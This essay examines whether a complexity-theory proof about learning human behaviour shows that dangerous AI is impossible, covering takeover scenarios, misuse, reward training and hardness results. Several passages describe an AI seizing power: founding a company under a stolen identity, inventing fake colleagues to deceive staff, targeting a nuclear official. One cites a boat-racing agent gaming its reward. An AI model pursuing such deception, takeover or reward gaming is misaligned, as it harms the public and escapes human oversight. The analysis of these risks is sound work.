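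### Takeover without exotic abilities

People dismiss those abstract arguments partly because the stories attached to them often involve self-replicating nanotechnology or hypnotic powers of persuasion. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tries to do without these. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI cannot improve itself much, that no revolutionary scientific discoveries remain, and that the AI can manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. It also assumes that safety research has failed and that the AI has an explicitly hostile goal, because the essay is about whether such a system could win, not why it would try.

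The system is still fast, with an excellent memory and a superior ability to plan. Nintil compares it to a version of Google whose employees share thoughts telepathically, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than normal people. In one scenario, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company over the internet. It hires a chief of staff, who never meets the reclusive founder and handles whatever has to happen in person. The company builds robots, and the AI invents extra colleagues on the internal messaging system so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots are good enough, the factory can run without people. In another scenario, the AI looks through a department store's hacked records, finds the name of someone in the American nuclear chain of command and works out when that person goes shopping.

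Nintil says that the "G" in AGI need not be taken literally. A system could be dangerous without being able to write poetry or bake bagels, as long as it had the abilities that matter in a competition for resources. This is a direct counterexample to the bridging premise if human likeness is understood in the theorem's sense, because a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person and never forgets anything does not behave like a human.

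But the scenarios still assume some humanlike abilities. Nintil also asks readers to imagine a system that can do any cognitive task that any living person can do. This AI might found a company, deceive its staff for years and bribe officials to obtain air defences, which would take an excellent grasp of people and institutions. The essay shows that a takeover might not require abilities far beyond human ones, but leaves open whether an AI with abilities well below human level could succeed.

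### Why taking power might require an understanding of people

Here the bridging premise has a serious defence. Chess has a fixed board and a fixed set of moves, and the loser accepts the result. People who realised that a machine was taking power from them could change the rules, cut its electricity, arrest its accomplices or do something that nobody has done before. A sceptic could argue as follows:

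1. To take power from people who resist, an AI must cope with whatever they do, over an unlimited range of situations.
2. To cope with that, it must be able to predict and influence people and their institutions.
3. An AI that can do this has, in effect, a good general model of which behaviours people show in which situations.
4. Such a model is what AI-by-Learning asks for, and the theorem says that nobody can feasibly learn it.
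5. So nobody can feasibly build, by learning, an AI that could take power.

This improves on the bridging premise alone because it explains why human likeness would matter. The AI would have to know how people behave, even if it didn't behave like a person itself, and a program with that knowledge could imitate people if asked to. The argument also fits van Rooij and colleagues' view that abilities such as language and reasoning are already general. Landgrebe and Smith would reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends their position against newer objections.

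Grace's essay supports the first two steps. She argues that humans owe their power mostly to the societies they live in and only a little to individual intelligence. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would still need money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy, and people can refuse to give it any of these. Grace also finds little sign that the cleverest people end up in charge; Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

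An AI that is brilliant in one area may also have serious gaps in others. *The Bullseye Framework*, an EA Forum essay arguing against AI doom, says that "idiot savant" AIs are plausible and even likely. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, so excellence in one area doesn't guarantee good sense in another. The essay predicts that AGI will be flawed, especially at tasks it was not originally meant for, such as conquering the planet.

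Even Nintil, who takes the risk seriously, concedes much of this. Without nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and developing good robots might be impossible without trial and error and experts on site. Nintil also doubts that any intelligence could reliably start a civil war in a chosen country, because the world is too noisy to predict that far ahead.

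The sceptic's argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3. An AI could benefit from predicting people without having a good general model of them. If it sends 100,000 fraudulent messages and one person in a thousand falls for them, it has 100 victims, even though its guess about any particular person was nearly always wrong. Similarly, a chess engine does not need to predict its opponent's reply if it can find a move that is good against every reply. Some attacks hardly involve human psychology. Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, needed somebody to plug in an infected USB drive, but after that it only had to act on machines.

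A different problem with step 4 is that the theorem concerns beating chance by even a tiny margin. If it applied to ordinary human behaviour, nobody could feasibly learn to predict that behaviour even slightly better than chance. But Nintil mentions that advertisers already use machine learning to estimate who will buy a product and decide whom to target. These predictions are often poor, but advertisers would not pay for them if they were no better than guessing. The sceptic could reply that slight prediction is learnable but good, general prediction is not. That may be true, but the theorem does not show it, because a distribution that allows slight prediction is not one of the hard distributions in the proof.

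A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework* replies to the point about savants that developers may well train AI in many of the abilities conquest would require, such as strategic planning, cybersecurity, running large organisations and getting people to do things. Businesses want all of these abilities, so this could happen without anyone intending a takeover. If so, taking power would be a more familiar task for an AI than the essay suggests, although running a company with willing employees would still be very different from defeating governments that resist.

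Grace does not think her points settle the matter. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's information and at coordinating with one another, the advantages society gives humans. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

### Misuse, accidents and takeover

Whether a dangerous system must think or act like a human may depend on the kind of danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe risks from AI agents that range from misuse by malicious people to a possibly irreversible loss of human control, and far simpler systems can cause accidents. A system might need to understand people to take control from them, but misuse and accidents could happen without that understanding.

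A system doesn't have to think or act like a human for someone to misuse it dangerously. The person misusing it supplies the goal, knows the victims and carries out the physical steps, so the system only has to supply whatever that person lacks. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger from superintelligence is that it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any AI escapes control. He thinks that many people find a rogue AI implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. People reassured by the Ingenia Theorem could easily make the same mistake.

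Some of those barriers are already fairly low. Nintil describes how a researcher recreated the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not infect humans, for about $100,000 and without exceptional biochemical skill. In 2021 the operator of an American oil pipeline paid criminals about $5 million to get its systems working again after a cyberattack. Neither case required a humanlike machine. We cannot tell from these cases how much AI would help attackers, and Nintil points out that AI could also help defenders find flaws first. But how much it would help attackers depends on how well AI systems do particular technical tasks, and a proof about human likeness has no bearing on that.

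A system needs even less humanlike ability to cause an accident. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* describes an AI that researchers trained to play *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus points, and never finished the race. A system that made the same kind of mistake while controlling a power grid could kill people. How bad an accident gets depends mainly on what people let the system control and how quickly they can stop it. A system that cannot outwit anybody is easier to stop, which is a reason to expect most accidents to stay limited. But that doesn't help if the damage is done in seconds, or if thousands of organisations rely on the same faulty system.

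The premise that a dangerous system must think or act like a human is somewhat plausible for takeover, and most plausible when a single AI has to act suddenly against people who are alert and united. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) asks whether humans, who increasingly lose games to AI, will also lose out once AI systems become similarly adept at navigating the real world. That condition matters a great deal, because being adept at the real world probably includes being good with people, and a program like AlphaGo Zero has no such ability.

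Other routes to a loss of control require less of an AI system. Nintil mentions, and sets aside, scenarios in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until the systems are in charge. People do this because it is convenient or because their competitors are doing the same, so no machine has to defeat anyone. The systems would have to do their jobs well enough for people to keep relying on them, but they could do them in ways very unlike a human's.

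Even for a sudden takeover, the sceptic's best argument supports only the weaker premise that the AI would need to be roughly as good as people at persuasion, planning and organisation. That premise is plausible, and it would be reassuring if no machine could acquire those abilities. But a system can have human-level ability and still fail the theorem's test, as the chess engine does. The sceptic would therefore need a separate proof that machines cannot learn those abilities by any feasible method, including trial and error, which does not rely on samples of human behaviour.

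## Whether the same proof would rule out learning dangerous skills

A sceptic who wants a proof about dangerous abilities could try reusing the existing one. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove something about human behaviour, but their reduction uses no facts about people. So perhaps the sceptic can replace human behaviour with a dangerous skill and get a theorem that nobody can feasibly learn that skill.

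### Putting attacks in place of behaviours

To apply the proof to attacking software, let s now be a target program, written as n bits, and let B be a finite set of possible attacks, such as inputs sent to a program. B_s contains the attacks that work on s by making it crash or reveal data it should protect. The learner receives random pairs of a target program and an attack that works on it. It must find a program of length at most K that picks working attacks slightly more often than chance. If 5 in 1,000 attacks work on any given target, chance is 0.5%.

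| In AI-by-Learning | In the attack version | In the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A situation s | A target program s | A string of bits, x |
| A behaviour b | An attack b | A single bit, y |
| The behaviours people show in s | The attacks that work on s | The correct value of y |
| The length limit K | The length limit K | The length limit k |

The reduction then goes as before. Perfect-vs-Chance is still NP-hard, because Hirahara's result is about strings and bits, whatever they represent. Suppose some fast method M solves the attack problem, and we give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the target and y as the attack. The repeated runs and tests from the original proof still work, because they only involve counting correct predictions. M would then solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which the standard assumptions rule out, so no fast method can learn to attack software.

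The sceptic could prove the same about choosing the message most likely to fool a particular person, or about any other skill that consists of giving good answers to questions.

The problem is in the step where M receives the samples. In that step, x is a string of encrypted shares, not software that anybody would run, and y is the result of a coin toss. Whether an attack works on a real program depends on what the program does when it runs, so nobody can pair programs with working attacks arbitrarily. The step is valid only if M must handle every pairing of strings and answers, including those that have nothing to do with software. The original proof contains the same step, with y standing for what a person does in situation x, although nobody has ever put a person in that situation.

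### What else the proof would rule out

Guerzhoy made essentially this objection in the critique he posted in 2024 and published in 2026. He tries the swap on a task computers have already learned, which is classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues trained a neural network that did this well. When photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, the same steps lead to the false conclusion that no feasible method can learn to classify the photographs.

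Guerzhoy sees three possible explanations. The formal definition may fail to capture what people mean by "intractable", the proof may be flawed, or the network may have learned ImageNet even though the task is intractable. To rule out the last possibility, he picks a much simpler task, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The swap works for this task too, even though a learner for it needs only a few lines of code. The learner can average the pixels in each example and put the cut-off between the brightest image labelled "dark" and the darkest labelled "bright". After 1,000 examples, it would typically misjudge well under 1% of new images.

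Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. In their informal account, D is the distribution of situations and what people do in them. In the formal proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, and the appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can hold under that definition. But then AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the general problem of learning a rule from examples, and theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 work that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

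The standard definition of learning makes "no assumptions" about the distribution D, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues put it. Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer can sample D efficiently. This restriction excludes very little, although Guerzhoy reads both their paper and a social media post by van Rooij as implying that it is important. It still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce, and distributions whose answers come from a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be infeasible to reverse.

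SAT is NP-hard, but some SAT formulas, such as 2-SAT formulas, are easy to solve. Guerzhoy compares human behaviour to one particular formula, which may be easy too. Human behaviour is only one of the distributions the theorem covers, and nobody has shown whether it is easy or hard to learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program, call it H, behaves as people do. A learning method that ignores its data and prints H is extremely fast, and it always succeeds if D is the human distribution and K is large enough to allow H. Nobody can write this method down, because nobody knows H, but it exists. So any proof that no fast method exists for that one distribution must contain a mistake. Complexity theory deals with methods that must handle a whole family of problems, so a theorem of this sort has to cover many distributions, not just the human one, and its relevance depends on which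 ones it covers.

This also weakens the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Dr. Ingenia's job is easier than a real engineer's because the data are perfect and the bar for success is very low, but the requirement to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample makes it harder, perhaps enormously harder. Guerzhoy points out that nobody has shown that the idealised problem is easier overall.

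Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a related criticism by comparing the theorem to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins work. But evolution does not draw proteins at random, and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could get one by modifying the other. Gyges thinks van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation, and objects that their argument would also rule out a phone's autocorrect.

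This misdescribes the proof, which is a reduction and does not use that number. The autocorrect example is still good, because the number of possible messages is enormous, yet people's typing has enough structure for a small program to predict their words much better than chance.

Gyges directs the same criticism at people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone because most possible minds would. Engineers do not pick minds at random, so anyone who rejects the theorem for ignoring structure should reject that argument too. Gyges concludes only that disaster is avoidable, not that AI is safe.

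### Why structure makes learning possible

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learning method has to favour some over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no bias works well for every problem. One version applies to any method trained on fewer than half of the possible inputs. For any such method, there is a distribution on which a perfect rule exists, but the method has at least a one in seven chance of learning a rule that gets at least an eighth of new inputs wrong.

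A method can still do excellently on problems that suit its bias. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, the kind that learned ImageNet. These networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so what they learn about the shape of a cat's ear in one corner also applies in the others. This suits photographs very well, but it would be useless for images of random dots.

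*The subset parity learning problem* describes a game that shows how much the choice of method can matter. Player A secretly chooses some of n positions. Each example is a random string of n bits and a label recording whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. Player B must commit in advance to a neural network and a way of training it by gradient descent, the standard procedure of many small adjustments that each reduce the error. The essay presents a theorem that, whatever network and settings B picks, B will almost certainly fail if the amount of training grows only polynomially with n.

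Yet Gaussian elimination can learn these data quickly, because each example is a linear equation about which positions are secret. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible secrets, but 110 examples are enough to identify the right one more than 99.9% of the time. Gradient descent fails here because the usual networks have the wrong bias for the problem.

A theorem about arbitrary distributions covers learners with every inductive bias, so choosing a better bias does not get around it, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that bias is not directly at issue in the proof. Bias becomes important if someone tries to repair the proof by replacing arbitrary distributions with human behaviour, because they would then have to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough to make learning feasible. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find the right bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

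Attacks on software have plenty of structure for a learner to exploit. Programmers repeat similar mistakes, such as copying data into a space too small to hold it, and a learner that has seen a mistake in one program can look for it in others. Real programs and successful attacks on them look nothing like Hirahara's encrypted shares. Some flaws may still be very hard to find, but a sceptic would need evidence about real software to know how many.

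### What the sceptic can take D to mean

If D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, then the theorem covers attacks on software. In the same sense, it also covers classifying ImageNet images and sorting bright images from dark ones. Machines have learned to do both, so the fact that the theorem covers a skill is no evidence that machines cannot learn it.

If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the theorem would be a specific and important claim about people, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would not rule out learning many dangerous skills, such as finding inputs that crash a program, because the right answers do not depend on what people do.

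A sceptic might look for a class of distributions somewhere in between. This is sensible, since engineers don't know in advance which distribution describes people and would like a method that works for all the plausible candidates. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, and says a proof of this would be very interesting. To be reassuring, though, such a proof would need a class that is hard to learn, includes dangerous skills, and leaves out everything machines have already learned. Neither Guerzhoy nor van Rooij and colleagues describe such a class.

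People might behave in truly unlearnable ways when they follow instructions. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the common view that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. That includes encrypting messages by hand, and nobody can predict the output of a good cipher without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps makes the behaviour easier to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, prediction may be impossible, but only because somebody has hidden the relevant information. He adds that computer code probably already exists for the complicated procedures people follow, and the learner might find that code in its training data.

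Another person without the key could not predict the message either, so a machine that failed at this would be no less capable than a human.

Encryption does offer some reassurance about one dangerous skill, breaking encryption. People trust good ciphers because experts have spent decades trying to break them and the designers deliberately chose hard cases. Most software has no such history. Programmers wrote it to do a job, and any difficulty an attacker has in finding its flaws is largely accidental.

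### Whether van Rooij and colleagues have replied

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), and the preprint's reference list does not include Guerzhoy's critique.

The published article makes a narrower claim than the preprint. According to the preprint, AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. According to the published article, they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way. The narrower claim is easier to believe, but it does not address whether the human distribution is one of those that are hard to learn.

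The original paper suggests a defence of using an arbitrary D. Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly answering people who call AGI inevitable, and such people need a guarantee of success. Nobody can describe the human distribution mathematically, so nobody can prove that a method will work on it in particular. A method that worked on every distribution would provide the guarantee, but the theorem shows that no such method exists. On this reading, the arbitrary D is deliberate, and the argument is a fair response to anyone who claims to have a guarantee. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

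But this defence removes what would be reassuring about the theorem. A hospital worried about attacks on its computers wants to know whether somebody might build a system that can carry them out, and it would be little comfort to hear that the builders had no guarantee of success.

### Language, reasoning and problem-solving

A sceptic could argue that dangerous skills are unlearnable because they depend on broader abilities that are unlearnable. If problem-solving is unlearnable, as van Rooij and colleagues hold, and attacking software requires problem-solving, then learning to attack software may also be infeasible.

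Their reason is that problem-solving, like language and reasoning, must handle an unbounded range of situations, but that alone doesn't make an ability hard to reproduce. Lists can be any length, for example, and simple algorithms sort all of them quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues discuss sorting themselves, to show that quite different algorithms can solve the same problem.

They seem to mean something richer, the ability to apply any belief to any problem. A person can play chess, work out why an angry opponent has left the room, and later use the episode in a novel, whereas a chess program can only play chess. This flexibility may well be what makes human cognition so hard to reproduce, but it does not appear in the mathematics. AI-by-Learning contains no measure of how many domains the situations come from, and in the reduction every "behaviour" is a single bit, which is about as narrow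 as a task can get. So if the proof established that flexible reasoning is unlearnable, it would establish the same about answering yes-or-no questions.

Van Rooij and colleagues leave room for narrow AI. They describe machine learning as a practical method for producing domain-specific systems, and in a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". This sensible concession matters a great deal for danger, because finding a common type of flaw in web servers looks like a well-circumscribed task, while keeping up a false identity for years among suspicious colleagues does not. So even if the theorem proved everything van Rooij and colleagues claim, it would be less reason to stop worrying about an AI that helps criminals break into computers than about one that schemes its way into power.

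Their argument against building a mind piece by piece has a similar limit, since every piece could be learnable even if the assembly is not. Suppose one system writes convincing emails in any language, another finds flaws in web servers, and a third picks out the valuable files from a stolen archive. A criminal can use them one after another without anyone learning how to combine them into a mind. Van Rooij and Guest emphasise that AI systems depend on a "human-in-the-loop" to make them work. If they are right, that is a reason to worry less about machines acting alone, but it does little to stop people who want to do harm and are willing to operate the systems themselves.

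### Learning from reward instead of examples

Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, but is given only samples of human behaviour and is judged only on how well the result agrees with that behaviour. A lot of machine learning has a different goal. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward may come from a person's judgement, the rules of a game or an automatic check.

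For attacks on software, the process could look like this:

1. The program being trained proposes an input for some target.
2. A checker runs the target on an isolated computer with that input.
3. If the target crashes, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. The training procedure makes proposals like the successful ones more likely.
5. The process starts again, with the same target or a new one.

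These steps include no human attacks. The learner can discover attacks that no person has thought of and get full credit for them. Under AI-by-Learning, the same attacks would count as failures because people would not have produced them.

Self-play provides a reward in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games never become too easy. The result was superhuman but narrow, because a copy trained to play chess can't do anything else.

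Dr. Ingenia can use self-play or rewards too, as van Rooij and colleagues might point out, but the resulting program would still have to match D, and practising chess doesn't help with that when D is an arbitrary distribution. The theorem is about how hard it is to match D. Someone who trains a program to crash software has a different goal, and can also make queries that Dr. Ingenia cannot, because the checker responds to any input the learner tries.

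Some hard learning problems become easy when the learner can ask questions. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can efficiently identify any finite-state machine, a very simple kind of computer, if it can test inputs of its own choosing and have its guesses corrected. Learning the same machines from random examples alone is at least as hard as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption scheme.

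Learning from reward can still be hard. Suppose a program reads a setting of the variables in a SAT formula and crashes only if that setting makes the formula true. Finding an input that crashes this program means solving the formula. So a fast method that could crash every crashable program would also be a fast method for SAT. Under the usual assumptions no such method exists, so no form of training could produce one. This is a worst-case result about a dangerous skill, and it doesn't depend on claims about human behaviour. But attackers do not need to crash every program, and little real software contains hard formulas of this kind.

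How hard it is to learn from reward depends largely on how informative the reward is. Suppose that a device has 40 switches and gives a reward of 1 only when all of them are set correctly. There are about 1.1 trillion possible settings, and a failed attempt rules out only one, so a learner would need about half a trillion attempts on average. Now suppose that the reward is the number of switches set correctly. There are just as many possible settings, but the learner can flip one switch at a time, keep the flips that raise the reward, and finish within 41 attempts.

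Natural selection is a search of this general kind, with survival and reproduction in place of a score. In his 2026 paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy uses it to challenge claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an event happened.

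This argument does not count against the Ingenia Theorem, because natural selection had no samples of human behaviour to learn from. But a sceptic who gives this reply admits that there is a route to human-level ability that the theorem does not cover. Natural selection also took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it is weak evidence about whether engineers could do something comparable in a few decades.

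Reward training is likely to work much better for some dangerous skills than for others. A computer can check in seconds whether an attack has crashed a program, and can run millions of such checks without anybody noticing. Checking whether a new pathogen spreads between people would take laboratory work or exposing people to it, and a computer simulation might be badly wrong. A plan to take over a government can be tried only once, because the people involved would not allow a second attempt, and the result might not be known for years. For skills like the last two, a learner would have to rely on simulations, practice at smaller tasks, or what people have written down.

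## What computational hardness leaves possible in practice

Suppose someone repaired the proof and showed that learning some dangerous ability, such as organising a coup, is NP-hard. There would be two reasons to feel safer, and one could hold without the other. Training a system to have that ability might take so long that nobody could build it. Or, if somebody did build a very intelligent system, the problems it had to solve to do harm might be too hard for it.

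### How long "intractable" is

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable when situations are trivially simple, but they write that any attempt to scale up to situations of human-level complexity "will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources", including time and samples. The theorem does not prove this second claim, which would be a good reason to think that nobody can build such a system. An intractable problem is one whose running time outgrows every polynomial, and some functions that do this grow much more slowly than others.

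| Running time | Polynomial? | Steps at n = 100 | Steps at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | Yes | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 2^√n | No | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| n^(log₂ n) | No | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 10⁵³ |
| 2ⁿ | No | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

At a billion steps a second and n = 100, a method that takes 2^√n steps finishes in a millionth of a second, one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about five and a half hours, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 40 trillion years. 2^√n stays below n³ until n reaches about 850, but at n = 10,000 the 2^√n method also needs 40 trillion years. So van Rooij and colleagues are right that the number of steps must become enormous for large enough n, but the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be.

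The paper's own figure for the number of situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation, roughly 10²⁷⁰, gives some idea of n for human life. Telling that many situations apart takes about 900 bits. The theorem is compatible with a running time of either 2^√n or 2ⁿ steps. With n = 900, the first is about a billion steps, or one second of computing, and the second is about 10²⁷¹ steps.

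A lower bound can grow faster than any polynomial and still be small at practical sizes. One example is a recent bound on computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. The permanent is a sum with one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column, and each term is the product of the numbers picked. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains a proof, released by Anthropic in November 2026, that computing it by additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. If c were 1, the bound would be about 5,800 operations at n = 100, which is less than n², and it would not pass n³ until n was about 134 million. The number of operations needed is probably far higher, because the best known methods take roughly 2ⁿ, but the proof doesn't establish that. A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish that solving it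 takes so many operations either.

The claim about samples is weaker still. Suppose Dr. Ingenia considers every program up to a million bits long. By a standard statistical bound, about 3.5 billion samples are enough to estimate the accuracy of all of them to within one percentage point. That is a lot of data but not an astronomical amount. Searching through the programs, however, might take astronomical time.

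A problem that counts as tractable can also be infeasible in practice. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but at n = 100 it needs 10²⁰⁰ steps.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, a sceptic had a better argument for astronomical running times. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Under ETH, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if 3-SAT took only n^(log₂ n) steps.

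Even the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not imply that every NP-hard problem takes 2ⁿ steps, because a reduction can make the input longer. If a reduction turns a formula with N variables into a learning problem of size n = N², then 2^N steps for the formula correspond to 2^√n steps for the learning problem. Still, by assuming ETH, theorists can set large lower bounds on the number of steps an "intractable" problem requires.

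ETH is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by a complexity theorist, describes OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, whose running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of at most a constant times

n × (log log n)/√(log n).

Under ETH, the exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of n, but here the fraction shrinks towards zero. Anthropic published a separate refutation of ETH, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

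The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1 for illustration, it is 1 when n is 65,536, 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴, and still about 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. The actual algorithm is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

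So the refutation doesn't make any hard problem easier today. It doesn't make AI-by-Learning easy in theory either, since the algorithm solves 3-SAT and its close relatives, not NP problems in general. Fortnow points out that it doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential methods for every problem in NP would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm than anyone has.

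The refutation does remove the main conjecture that people used to infer that NP-hard problems take exponential time. A sceptic could adopt a weaker conjecture, such as that 3-SAT takes at least 2^√n steps, which is consistent with everything known and would still make large enough problems infeasible to solve. But the refutation should lower confidence in exact conjectures of this kind. Fortnow admitted in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the strong form of ETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, the strong form has also been disproved.

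There is more reason to believe P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from about two years earlier on why people believed various hardness conjectures. One reason was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed. The notes give a second reason for P ≠ NP and call it more compelling: a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The 3SUM conjecture, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, was supported only by failed searches and a group of 15 to 20 equivalent problems, and it has now been disproved as well. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, does not expect AI to settle it soon.

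### Ways round a hard problem

Computers routinely deal with NP-hard problems. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects the ways they do this, in reply to people who think computational complexity will keep AI weak. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, it is infeasible to check every tour of even 50 cities, yet people have found the optimal tour for a case with 85,900 cities. For a map of 1,904,711 places around the world, by 2007 they had found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one.

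Both results required giving up a guarantee. The program that found the first tour isn't guaranteed to work quickly on every map of that size, and the people who found the second accepted a tour that might not be the best. Planning software has also solved SAT formulas with more than a million variables and 100 million conditions, because formulas from real planning tasks have a lot of structure. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will ever beat the standard method in today's SAT solvers, even though the standard method has no comparable guarantee.

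Gwern lists several other ways to get around computational hardness. A program can make random choices and accept a small chance of error. It can also specialise, as when software sorts numbers faster than any method that must be able to sort anything. Better code and special chips can make it several orders of magnitude faster, a gain that complexity theory deliberately ignores. People can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow white lines painted on the floor.

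Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem rules out some of these routes. It holds even if the learner can make random choices, fails most of the time, and produces a program only slightly better than chance, so the fact that approximation is often easy does not refute it. Dr. Ingenia could still hope that human behaviour is an easy special case, use faster machines at a fixed n, or change the problem. The last option may be the most useful. For example, a company that wants a program to book flights can give it direct access to the airline's database instead of teaching it to use a website as a person would.

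Other problems are also hard to approximate. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard technique guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. This is again a worst-case result, so a program may do much better than 88% on the networks people care about, but nobody can assume that a good approximation can always be found efficiently.

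Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Some readers of Gwern's essay think this is too strong, and they have a point. Complexity results are a decent guide to which problems are hard in practice, though there are many exceptions. For example, sorting a list of n items takes about n log n steps, which is good reason to expect sorting to be easy. Nobody has a polynomial method for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer, so there is good reason to expect that to be hard. The guide is especially useful when the hardness result is about typical cases and approximate answers.

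The rule is least reliable for problems that nature or people have already made easier. The writer Ramez Naam cited protein folding as an exponentially hard problem that would hold AI back. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Natural proteins have to fold quickly and reliably for cells to work, so they are not the worst cases. Human behaviour may be similar, because children learn a lot of it in a few years from limited data. But evolution shaped children's brains to learn it, so their success is weaker evidence that a machine without such a brain could do the same.

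### Whether hard problems would confine a powerful AI

Naam mainly argued that an AI, once it existed, could not improve itself into something godlike almost instantly. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the self-improvement would stop.

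Gwern replies that an AI could match its own level just by copying itself, and that nothing forces it to keep using the same amount of computing power. If each improvement takes more computation than the last, it can buy more computers, at least for a while. Gwern also thinks Naam asks for too much, because self-improvement doesn't have to go on forever to matter. It might stop well above human level. These are good replies, but Naam's conclusion about speed still partly holds, because buying chips and building data centres takes time and would give people more chance to notice.

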